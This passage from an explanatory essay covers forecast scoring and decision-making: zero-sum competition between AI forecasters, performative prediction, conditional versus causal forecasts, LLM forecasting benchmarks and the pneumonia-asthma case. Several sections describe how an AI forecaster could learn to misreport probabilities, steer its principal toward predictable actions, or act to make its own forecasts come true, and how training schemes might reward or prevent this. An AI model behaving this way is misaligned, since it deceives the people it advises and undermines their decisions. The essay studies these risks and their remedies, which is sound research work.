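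The principal also needs a way to handle disagreement between forecasts. In Hudson's main version she is optimistic, meaning that for each action she believes whichever forecast she likes better. She then takes the action that looks best. The example with chances of 50% and 25% shows why a forecaster gains nothing by lying under the Brier rule.

Suppose one forecaster says 20% for the better action and the other honestly says 50%. The principal believes the 50% and takes that action, and the liar loses 0.18. If both say 20%, she takes the worse action and both receive zero, but either could win 0.18 by saying 50%, because she would then take the better action. If both instead exaggerate the worse action's chances and say 60%, she takes it and both again receive zero. Either could then win 0.245 by switching to an honest 25%, because she would still believe the other's 60% and take the worse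 action.

Hudson's general proof follows the same steps. A set of reports is an equilibrium if no forecaster could do better by changing only their own report. In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a reward of zero, because one who expected less could do better by copying a rival. So if a lie gives any forecaster a way to expect more than zero, the reports aren't an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, therefore, the principal takes her best action and everyone forecasts it honestly.

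The forecasters have no reason to lie about the actions the principal doesn't take, but not much reason to be careful either. The rule discourages extreme lies, because a rival could exploit them by persuading the principal to take the action in question. How extreme a lie has to be before a rival can exploit it depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster says 0% for the action whose true chance is 25%. To get it chosen, the rival would have to claim more than 50%, which is an even bigger error, so the lie is safe under the Brier rule. It isn't safe under the log rule, because a forecaster who says 0% expects an infinite loss if the principal takes the action.

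Hudson also proves that if a symmetric scoring rule leads the principal to her best action and makes the forecasters honest about it, the rule must be zero-sum. This uniqueness theorem doesn't cover share schemes, because they aren't symmetric. Hudson concludes that AI systems are very unlikely to get incentives for honesty by accident, and that developers would have to deliberately build in the competition.

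Optimism may be hard for a principal to keep up, since it means ignoring the more pessimistic forecast whenever two forecasters disagree. She could average the forecasts instead. Hudson shows that this works with two forecasters if her preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, which expected utility does. Averaging can fail with more than two forecasters. Suppose ten forecasters all say 0% for the better action and 25% for the worse one. If one of them switches to the truth, which is 100% and 0%, the averages move only to 10% and 22.5%. The principal still takes the worse action, so no forecaster can gain by being the only one to tell the truth. She can fix this by introducing a small probability that one forecaster, chosen at random, is left out.

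The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them knows more than the others, it again has an incentive to steer the principal. Suppose that two actions have chances of 50% and 40%, and that one forecaster mistakenly believes the second is only 10%. A better-informed forecaster can claim 51% for the second action, so the optimistic principal takes it. The claim is wrong by 11 percentage points and the rival's forecast is wrong by 30, so the better-informed forecaster expects to win about 0.16. Like the trader in the solar and wind example, it gains by steering the principal towards the action that others have most misjudged.

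Two copies of the same AI model would share nearly all their information, and in Hudson's training experiments, small differences between copies did not lead to dishonesty. But the competition restrains the copies only if they care about their scores. If both had learned some other goal, they could cooperate to pursue it.

A conditional forecast can also influence the outcome if the action is vague. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing a restaurant for lunch. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal at a certain restaurant might lead her to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this, but the list could be enormous. Hudson proves that the principal can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half, asking for forecasts about each half and keeping the preferred one. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000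 actions.

Zero-sum scoring makes randomising safer too. A principal who wants honest forecasts for several actions needs to randomise only among those she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. The doctor could sometimes give treatment C to learn more about it without ever having to give treatment B.

### Forecasting something the decision cannot change

Sometimes the principal can avoid the problem by asking for a forecast of something the decision can't affect. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. Her choice can't affect whether it rains, so she can score a rain forecast in the ordinary way and act on it every time.

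The forecaster may still care where the ceremony takes place. In Boutilier's example, the forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall and might get a small kickback. Suppose the mayor will choose the hall if the chance of rain is above 40%, the forecaster believes it is 35%, and the kickback is worth 0.05 on the scale of the Brier score. Saying just over 40% lowers the forecaster's expected score by only about 0.005, so the forecaster gains by lying. Boutilier's solution is to compensate the forecaster so that the payment and the private benefit add up to a proper score. Here the mayor would pay an extra 0.05 whenever she chose the park. She can do this exactly only if she knows how much the forecaster stands to gain. If she knows it only roughly, the forecaster can still gain from some lies, but Boutilier derives limits on how large those lies can be and how much they can harm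 her.

In most choices, unlike the mayor's, the outcome that matters depends on the action. For these, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest scoring forecasts of something that already exists and is correlated with that outcome. They imagine a company choosing which of two product lines to launch. The decision maker has private evidence about one of them, such as an early test result. She asks experts to forecast what her evidence shows, scores them against it, and then launches the product that looks best. Her choice can't change the test result, so the experts have no reason to influence that choice, and she never has to launch the product that looks worse to keep them honest.

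In the simulations, a signal about a product is favourable two thirds of the time if the product would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. If an expert starts from even odds and sees a favourable signal, the chance of success rises to 2/3. The expert's forecast of the chance that the principal's own signal will be favourable is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. In this set-up, the principal can recover the 2/3 chance of success by multiplying the forecast by three and subtracting 1. If her own signal is also favourable, the chance of success rises to 80%, and if it isn't, the chance falls back to 50%.

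In a simulation, three experts learned from their scores over around five million rounds. By the end, the principal chose as well as a calculation that had access to everyone's signals.

A weak signal also weakens the reward for honesty. In this example, understating a product's chance of success by 30 points changes the forecast of the signal by only 10 points. Under the Brier rule, the lie lowers the expected reward by 0.02, compared with 0.18 if the principal could score the forecast of success directly. The principal also has to know, or learn from experience, how the signal relates to success, which may be impossible for an action that nobody has tried before.

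A principal with no evidence of her own can get a signal from an expert. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest offering one expert a share of the profit in return for an honest signal, and asking the others to forecast that signal. Alternatively, she can ask two experts for their signals separately and reward them for agreeing, using their record on earlier tasks to penalise those who always give the same answer. The second method lets her pay the experts without waiting for the result of her decision. Both methods fail if the experts collude.

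### Does the principal have to spell out her values?

Shares and competing forecasters both lead the principal to her best action without randomising. Hudson objects that shares require her to specify her utility function. If she could do that well, she could train an AI system to pursue her goals directly and might not need an adviser that only makes forecasts.

Oesterheld disagrees. Under the share rule, the principal doesn't need a formula that covers every possible outcome. She waits to see what happens, decides how good that result is, and pays accordingly. She can also make the choice herself by asking for a full forecast for each action and choosing the action she prefers. She then pays the adviser by comparing the expected utility she calculated from its forecast with the utility she obtained. With competing forecasters, she never has to put a number on a result, but she has to compare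 whole probability distributions. These could be enormous for a realistic decision, and Oesterheld thinks comparing them is harder.

Hudson thinks it is safer for a person to see the forecasts and choose than to let a utility function choose, because a function with a mistake in it will push steadily towards outcomes that the mistake makes look good. Oesterheld replies that both methods allow a person to choose. He also worries that forecasters would learn to make distributions look good to whoever judges them. People reason badly about risk in predictable ways, and a system that learned to exploit this could win approval for a poor action. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to get higher ratings, carries a similar danger.

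If the principal wants a full forecast as well as a recommendation, Oesterheld suggests using two advisers. One recommends an action and receives shares in the result. The other forecasts what that action will lead to and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second adviser can't influence which action is chosen, and the two don't need to have the same information. Hudson's method has one advantage over this arrangement because it works for any consistent ranking of distributions, including that of a principal who cares about risk in ways that expected utility can't represent.

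Oesterheld's worry about flattering forecasts depends on how well Hudson's assumptions hold. If all the forecasters know the same things, none of them gains from having a particular action chosen, so none has a reason to flatter it. If they know different things, exaggeration can increase a forecaster's reward, as the example of the forecaster who claimed 51% for a 40% chance shows. Hudson points out that judging results instead of forecasts has a similar weakness, because an action can change what the principal wants or her ability to report honestly how things turned out. An adviser whose reward depends on the principal's verdict would gain from an action that left her satisfied with a bad result.

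## Do trained AI systems behave this way?

Hudson has trained models that steer a principal towards predictable actions and leave her worse off, but only in a small simulation built to reward this. No published study appears to have found the same behaviour in a deployed AI system or a frontier model. Developers mostly train forecasting models on questions whose answers the models cannot affect, so this training gives them no incentive to steer anyone. Training or using the models differently could create one.

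### Two ways to raise a score

In the simplest case, people hear a single forecast and respond to it. Suppose a well-known AI system forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and people give more readily to campaigns they expect to succeed. If the system forecasts a 70% chance of success, the true chance is 70%. Raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true chance by 2.5 points, and lowering it by ten reduces the true chance by the same amount, so 70% is the only forecast that matches the true chance.

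Suppose also that the system earns a reward that developers commonly use for language-model forecasters:

R = −(p − y)²

The stated probability is p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is half the two-outcome Brier score, so it is strictly proper. A forecast of 70% scores −0.21 on average. A forecast of 80% raises the true chance to 72.5% and scores −0.205, the system's highest possible average, even though it is off by 7.5 points.

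To see why, write f(p) for the true chance after the system announces p. As p rises, the expected reward changes at the rate

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1) × f′(p)

The first term is the gain from being more accurate, and it is zero when the forecast matches the true chance. The second is the gain from making the event more predictable. It depends on f′(p), which measures how strongly the forecast moves the true chance (0.25 in this example). At 70% the first term is zero but the second is 0.1, so the system gains by raising its forecast. At 80% the two terms cancel. An honest forecast can therefore score best only if it is 50%, if small changes to it don't affect the true chance, or if it is 0% or 100%.

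Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem entirely, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme. They also limit how wrong it can be. For the Brier rule with two outcomes, their bound becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

where L is the greatest rate at which the forecast can move the true chance. In the crowdfunding example this gives 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5 points, which is exactly the error. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from misreporting.

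With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as she likes by choosing an unusual scoring rule. But the exponential rules that Oesterheld and colleagues use penalize small mistakes very unevenly. To keep the error in this example below one point, the penalty for a small mistake would have to be about 65 times as large when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

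### What ordinary training leaves out

Training on past data follows only the first term. It moves each forecast towards a recorded outcome that the forecast can't affect, so f′(p) is zero.

Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this can remain true when a model learns from events it has influenced. This depends on the program treating each outcome as a fixed fact once it has happened. Suppose the crowdfunding forecaster starts at 50%. The true chance is then 65%, so retraining moves the forecast to 65%. This raises the true chance to 68.75%, and with further rounds both numbers converge to 70%.

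Machine-learning researchers call the 70% forecast performatively stable, because it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces. They call the 80% forecast performatively optimal, because it gets the best score once its influence on the outcome is included. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe the optimal forecast as usually the more desirable target because its expected loss is lower. Some researchers are therefore developing methods that deliberately follow the second term, which Oesterheld and colleagues regard as a reason for a forecaster to misreport.

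A stable forecast can still do harm. In the earlier bank-run example, repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 10% if it starts below 60%, and 90% if it starts above. A forecaster that settled on 90% would be honest and have no incentive to cause a bank run, but would probably cause one anyway.

Treutlein and Hudson warn that some kinds of reinforcement learning bring the second term back. In a policy-gradient method, the program samples answers, gets a reward for each, and makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Over many similar campaigns, forecasts of 80% would receive slightly more reward than forecasts of 70%, so the program would become more likely to give them, even without any model of how donors behave. Developers of language-model forecasters use such methods, so they depend on choosing questions that the model cannot influence.

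### Four routes to the same behaviour

Hudson gives four ways in which a model could learn to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to.

The first is search. A model might consider several possible forecasts, estimate how each would score, and give the one it expects to score best. Developers could build in this kind of search, or the model could learn it during training.

The second is selection among models. Suppose a firm tries several versions of an adviser with its clients and keeps the one with the most accurate record. In Othman and Sandholm's example, where two actions have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, a version that reports these chances truthfully scores −0.25 on average under the reward R. A version whose false forecast leads the client to choose the worse action scores −0.1875, so the firm keeps that version. Competition between companies could have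 the same effect, as could an automated search for training settings that ranks each setting by the resulting forecaster's total score.

The third route is generalisation, which means how a model behaves in situations that its training didn't cover. On past data, a model that states the probability it believes scores the same as one that states whatever number will score best. The two differ only after deployment, when forecasts start to have effects. Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give a reason to expect the honest policy. Both policies require the model to estimate the probabilities, but the other one needs an extra calculation that gains nothing in training. However, they think a model is unlikely to ignore all the effects of its forecasts by default, and they don't know how to train one to do so. No experiment in either work tests which policy a large model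 learns.

Hudson's fourth route is that developers might build powerful models without gradient-based training, the gradual adjustment they use today. The reasons for expecting ordinary training to leave out the second term might not apply to another method. This is hard to assess until someone proposes a specific method.

### An experiment with a simulated principal

Hudson's experiment builds the incentive directly into the training, so it does not test these four routes. A simulated principal chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. Eight further variables describe the situation. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities, and the principal has randomly generated preferences. She usually picks an action that looks good according to the forecasts but sometimes picks a worse one.

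A second network learns to forecast the outcome of every action and is scored, using the log score, on its forecast for the action the principal takes. The training program calculates how a small change in the forecasts would change her choice and, through it, the expected score. It then adjusts the forecaster to raise the expected score, both by making the forecasts more accurate and by changing which action she takes.

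Hudson compared this training with zero-sum training, in which the forecaster earns the difference between its score and a rival's. In one version the rival was an identical copy. In the other, both forecasts came from the same model, but the program randomly switched off different parts of it for each, so that they disagreed slightly. The two versions gave similar results:

| | Ordinary score | Zero-sum score |
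|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on chosen actions | Rose the most | Rose |
| Accuracy over all eight actions | Rose, then fell sharply | Rose |
| Principal's utility | Levelled off early | Kept rising to a higher level |

Under the ordinary score, the principal's utility stopped improving at about the point where the two measures of accuracy began to diverge. Someone who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would have thought this forecaster was the best.

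Hudson explains why the problem reinforces itself. The model scores badly if the principal takes an action for which its forecast is inaccurate, so training pushes it to make her avoid that action. Training also discourages the model from correcting the forecast if the correction would make her more likely to choose the action.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training with an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as ordinary training that ignored the forecaster's influence. Training with two slightly different forecasts worked faster and left the principal better off. Hudson suspects this was because the principal tried a wider range of actions. The main results did not change much when Hudson used the Brier rule instead of the log rule, or when the model first trained on historical data. Training first on historical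 data therefore gives little protection if later training rewards steering.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to steer when its training rewards steering, and that this can hurt the principal even though she sees a forecast for every action. It doesn't show how often real training would contain such a reward, because Hudson built the reward into the experiment. The simulated principal also responds to forecasts by a fixed formula that the training program can differentiate. Developers usually have no such formula for their users, and a real client might notice bad results and stop listening. The evidence for zero-sum training is also limited, since both forecasts came from the same small model or a copy of it.

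### How developers train language-model forecasters

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a date before betting closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning, output a probability and received R. They used each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let the model memorise the answers.

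They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. The new model was also better calibrated than o1.

One of the training methods tested produced extreme forecasts. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides by the spread of the rewards, which shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes. In a model trained this way, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. A forecaster trying to make events more predictable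 would also give extreme forecasts, but this model had no influence on the events, so overconfidence alone is poor evidence that a model is steering events.

Later projects have kept the same kind of reward and changed how the model gathers evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that runs its own web searches, restricted to pages published before each question's cutoff date. The model forecast better than the four leading models it was compared with, including Claude Opus 4.5. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards a model for a series of forecasts on successive dates, and proves that the best forecasts earn the highest total reward as long as no information about the outcome leaks in. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), training with a proper scoring rule halved a model's calibration error. None of this training can reward steering,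 because the events had already happened.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, train models to forecast events that have not happened yet. Every evening their system gives a model up to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will reach a certain range. It stores the forecasts and calculates the rewards once the answers are available. On average, about 36% of the answers were still missing at the scheduled time, and the system discarded those questions. Over eight days of training, three models became more accurate and better calibrated.

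The stored forecasts have no obvious way to influence the next day's events. Even if they did, the training method, GRPO, would remove most of the incentive to make those events more predictable. The model makes four forecasts for each question, and GRPO compares each forecast's reward with the average of the four. All four are scored against the same outcome, so a more predictable outcome raises all their rewards and gives none of them much advantage. This comparison is close to Hudson's zero-sum score, although Han and colleagues did not choose GRPO for that purpose. The incentive would return if each forecast led to a separate decision with its own outcome.

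Good results on these tests don't show how a model would behave if its forecasts had real consequences. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that published forecasts can move the markets they predict, but that existing evaluations have not yet established such effects. Some of those evaluations replay historical data, and others have yet to report results from live markets. Even if a forecast did move a market, that would not show that the model had learned to make forecasts for that purpose.

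### Questions that take years to resolve

Developers can't easily use this kind of training for events that are years away, because the reward would arrive too late. They could ask a person or another model to grade the forecast immediately, but this would reward answers that sound convincing. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, proposes a chain of shorter forecasts instead. For an election in November, the steps would be:

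1. In August, the model forecasts what it will say in September.
2. In September, it forecasts what it will say in October, and the developers score the August answer against this one.
3. In October, it forecasts the election itself, and they score the September answer.
4. In November, they score the October answer against the result.

A model that predicts its later answer will be accurate does best by forecasting the election result at every step. Arun stresses that the final comparison with the real result is essential. Without it, the model could give any answer, as long as it kept giving the same one.

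The proposal works best if the forecasts don't affect the result. Arun imagines several AI companies that ask such a system whether their competitors will be cautious about releasing new models. It forecasts that most will speed up, so each company decides waiting is too risky, and the forecast comes true. Arun thinks the problem could become much harder if the AI system also acts in the world between forecasts, since it would have more ways to bring about what it predicted.

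### Uses that would create the incentive

The clearest way to create the incentive would be to reward an adviser for accuracy on decisions it helped shape. Suppose a company's model advises thousands of clients, who each take the action with the higher stated chance of success. The company then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for accurate forecasts about the actions they took. As in Othman and Sandholm's example, lying can earn more reward than honesty, so the training would make lying more common. Subtracting an average reward would not cancel lying's advantage, because each client's decision has its own outcome.

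The company could train more safely on the same records by treating each client's choice and its result as fixed, and fitting the model's forecast for the chosen action to that result. This would not reward the model for changing what clients choose, but it also would not correct mistakes about actions that nobody takes. The company would reintroduce the incentive to influence clients' choices if it trained several models this way and kept the one with the best record among clients.

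Publishing forecasts about elections or share prices would create a similar incentive if the developers then rewarded the model for those forecasts. Giving a forecasting model tools could also create one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes a model that tries to be accurate when it makes a forecast from one that tries to have been accurate once the result is known. The second kind would use any later opportunity to make its forecast come true. The two behave identically on past data, which offers no such opportunities.

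One safeguard, which *Underspecification of Oracle AI* credits to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, is for developers to keep a small, random share of forecasts secret until the event is over and train the model only on those. A secret forecast can't affect the event, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing it. If the model is an adviser, its principal would sometimes have to decide without advice, and the developers would have much less data to train on. The secrecy can also fail. A user who doesn't get an answer may ask the same question in different words, and two companies that each hide their own model's forecasts may still act on each other's.

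## Why can a correct forecast point to the wrong action?

An adviser who gains nothing from influencing a decision can still mislead the decision-maker with an accurate forecast. The decision-maker needs to know what difference each action would make, but the forecast may instead reflect what the action would reveal about the world, or how patients have fared under the treatment doctors usually give.

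### A law that looks dangerous

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, estimated the probability that an event caused mainly by AI will do more than $1 billion in damage. Its estimate was 62% if the US passes a law before the end of 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced AI models, and 8% if it doesn't.

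A policymaker who read these numbers as the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely. But in its written reasoning, the model put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, because both the president and Congress opposed one. By that reasoning, if a pause passed anyway, some shock had probably changed their minds, and the same shock would make serious damage more likely. FutureSearch thinks the answer is well reasoned and the question is flawed.

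A simple model with invented numbers shows how a helpful law can look harmful. Suppose that:

- There is a 5% chance of a shock.
- The law passes in 50% of cases with a shock and 1% of cases without one.
- Without the law, the chance of serious damage is 80% after a shock and 8% otherwise. The law cuts these to 60% and 6%.

The law lowers the risk of serious damage by a quarter whether or not there is a shock. Out of 10,000 possible versions of the coming year, 500 have a shock, and the law passes in 250 of those. It also passes in 95 of the 9,500 years without a shock. Of the 345 years with the law, 72% have a shock and about 156 (45%) have serious damage. Of the 9,655 years without the law, only 250 have a shock and about 952 (10%) have serious damage.

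To find the law's effect, suppose instead that it passes in all 10,000 years. Serious damage then occurs in 300 of the years with a shock and 570 of the years without one, or 8.7% overall. If the law never passes, the figures are 400 and 760, or 11.6%.

| | With the law | Without the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 45% | 10% | +35 points |
| Causal forecast | 8.7% | 11.6% | −2.9 points |

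The conditional forecast is P(damage | law). Statisticians write the causal one as P(damage | do(law)), where "do" means that somebody imposes the law regardless of circumstances. If s stands for whether there is a shock, then

P(damage | law) = Σₛ P(s | law) × P(damage | law, s)

P(damage | do(law)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(damage | law, s)

The formulas differ only in the weight they give to a shock, 72% in the first and 5% in the second. A policymaker who knows whether there has been a shock can avoid the problem by saying so. The forecasts will then be 60% with the law and 80% without it, or 6% and 8%, and either pair favours the law. But she has to realise that shocks matter, and real laws have many causes that she might not think to mention.

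The 45% is the right estimate for someone who isn't making the decision. For example, an insurer who learns only that the law has passed should raise its estimate of the risk to 45%, because the news suggests that something has gone wrong. In its documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch recommends conditional forecasts for questions about how the world might turn out, and offers a separate tool for choices that the user controls.

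The same confusion can make an action look too good. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, points out that a donor's gift is evidence that a project will succeed, because she wouldn't have funded it if she expected it to fail. Suppose half of projects are strong and half weak, and a gift raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for a strong project and from 10% to 20% for a weak one. If the donor funds 80% of the strong projects and 20% of the weak ones, then 52% of the funded projects succeed, compared with 18% of the unfunded ones. The money accounts for only 10 points of that 34-point gap.

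Conditional forecasts still have an advantage over a single forecast when people will act on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of officials who will impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave, no single forecast can be right, because a high one triggers distancing and a low one lets the wave happen. Two conditional forecasts, of many infections if officials do nothing and few if they act, are right whatever the officials decide. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision, and no hidden cause influences both that decision and the infections. In the law example, the shock is such a hidden cause.

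### Asking for effects

Users of prediction markets have known about the problem for years. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* warned in 2022 that markets in conditional forecasts generally have the same weaknesses as observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without controlling who does what. Dynomight later used the same point to criticize futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by comparing such markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that even if the markets gave perfect conditional probabilities, these would be "the wrong thing" for making a decision.

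One remedy is to randomise, which Chen and colleagues also used to remove the adviser's incentive to steer. If a coin flip determines whether the law passes, a shock can't influence the decision, so the conditional and causal forecasts agree. But the coin flip has to determine every case that counts towards the forecast. If it determines only 1% of them and the usual political process determines the rest, the conditional forecast in the example falls only from 45% to 40%. The principal therefore has to cancel all bets on cases that weren't decided by the coin flip.

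If a coin flip rarely settles the decision, the stakes have to be larger to compensate, as in Chen and colleagues' scheme. Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a defence of futarchy, suggest a cheap way to do this. Someone with 1,000 questions could open a market on each and announce that only one, chosen at random, will pay out, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. This might suit a company with many small decisions, but a legislature is unlikely to decide by lot whether to pause AI development.

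FutureSearch takes a more informal approach. It says that human advisers manage to give causal forecasts in conversation without drawing causal diagrams, and that an AI forecaster can do so too if four conditions hold:

1. **One specific person is deciding.** If a committee decides, the forecaster starts to reason about what would bring its members round.
2. **That person supplies the context.** Without it, the forecaster often has little to add.
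3. **The decision is soon.** Otherwise the forecaster has to guess how the world will change in the meantime.
4. **The decision is hard to undo.** If Congress can pass a law next month instead of this month, a forecast for "no law this month" has to cover that possibility.

A typical grant meets all four conditions. The funder has the application in front of her, decides within the current funding round, and can't get the money back. A pause on AI training clearly fails the first, because it needs the agreement of Congress and the president.

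The second condition probably does the most to separate cause from correlation. Once a forecaster knows everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, the choice is no longer evidence about those influences. If the donor explains why she thinks a project is strong, the forecasts become 60% with her gift and 50% without it, and the difference is the gift's true effect. But she may not be able to explain a hunch, and the application is an incomplete account of the project because its writer wants the money.

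FutureSearch also instructs its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and include other people's reactions. Those reactions matter because a causal question can have several versions. For example, a public grant may attract other funders, who would get no signal from an anonymous one.

There is little evidence that this method works. FutureSearch says the method "appears to work as well as a great human forecaster", but it bases this claim on reading the forecaster's reasoning. The track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, and it reports no comparison of its tool's predicted effects with measured effects. FutureSearch also sells the tool, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It acknowledges that it has no general solution and that it did not fix the AI pause example.

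### Can language models forecast effects?

Some recent experiments have asked language models directly about the effects of actions. In the most encouraging, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all were randomised experiments, so the correct answers were causal effects.

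The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a common scale for comparing effects on different outcomes. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The model's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that guess and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Its 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time. Its errors tended to be larger when its ranges were wider, so a principal could tell which forecasts to trust less.

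These results suggest that a model can do well when asked directly about an effect. They come from interventions that researchers could describe precisely and test in an experiment, so they don't cover one-off decisions such as a national pause on AI training. Vivalt also didn't test whether the forecasts improved anyone's decisions.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four older models on 40 policy findings from published research. The models chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and were right 69.3% of the time. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 94.3% and the worst, GPT-4.1, scored 51.7%. The models were right only 39% of the time on a well-known study in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began to fine them for it.

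In He's tests, the models' accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. The models were right 72% of the time when asked a plain question and 93.1% of the time when told to think step by step. When the prompt included a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy fell to 34.2%. A principal who mentions her own opinion when asking for advice might therefore get a worse answer.

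The main argument in He's paper is that models reason poorly when the truth is counter-intuitive. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious findings but only 13.8 for counter-intuitive ones. Overall, though, the models did about equally well on both, at 68.2% and 69%. The paper also provides little evidence about forecasting, because He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data.

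An AI can know a policy's effect without knowing how to measure it. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to design studies to identify the effects of 744 real policies. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 overall and picked the right statistical model only 49.3% of the time. An adviser with this weakness might judge well which policies work but still misread a principal's own data.

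In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds to test conditional and causal forecasts separately. They could run a simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, so they knew the true probabilities. To test conditional forecasts, they showed 24 models the state of a strategy game, told them one fact about what happened later, and asked how likely another event was. When the fact mattered, the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. None did better than a baseline that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games.

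The causal forecasts were about a simulated epidemic in which 25%, 50% or 90% of people receive a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but this is a low bar. When the models forecast the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a simple set of epidemic equations. Comparing the epidemic test with the strategy game also doesn't show that causal questions are easier for language models, because the models did badly on the game in general, losing to the baseline on its ordinary questions too.

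A model trained to imitate people may also be poor at predicting how they would respond to something new. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of two field experiments that raised Covid-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. It warns that even models that identify an experiment's main effects may exaggerate how large those effects are. A decision-maker could then choose a programme that isn't worth its cost, even though the model was right that the programme helps.

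### Patients with asthma

In a well-known example from medicine, a correct forecast would have led to the wrong treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

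Another model in the project produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the forecast to decide whom to send home would have taken that treatment away from them.

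Suppose asthma patients have a 5% chance of dying with intensive care and a 20% chance at home, while other patients have an 11% chance. A model trained on records in which asthma patients received intensive care correctly predicts a 5% risk for them. If the hospital sends the lowest-risk patients home, asthma patients are among the first to go, and their risk quadruples. More records of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

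Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem either, because doctors there would still be sending asthma patients to intensive care. The researchers noticed it only because they could read the rule. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and worried that the networks had also learned others nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and looked safe for that reason. The team decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, where they could correct the number attached to asthma by hand.

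Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using records of 14,199 patients. It again rated asthma patients as lower risk, and did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they couldn't confirm this from the model. Correcting such a pattern by hand makes the model less accurate on past records, so a team that judged models only by accuracy would have a reason to leave the pattern in.

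Like the 45% forecast for the AI law, the uncorrected prediction has a proper use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says the original model is good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive. The model needs to be corrected before doctors use it to choose that care.

### Treating the wrong half

The asthma forecast was misleading because it didn't show the benefit of treatment. Even when everyone knows that patients were treated, a forecast can mislead the principal if they assume that patients with the best prospects benefit most from treatment.

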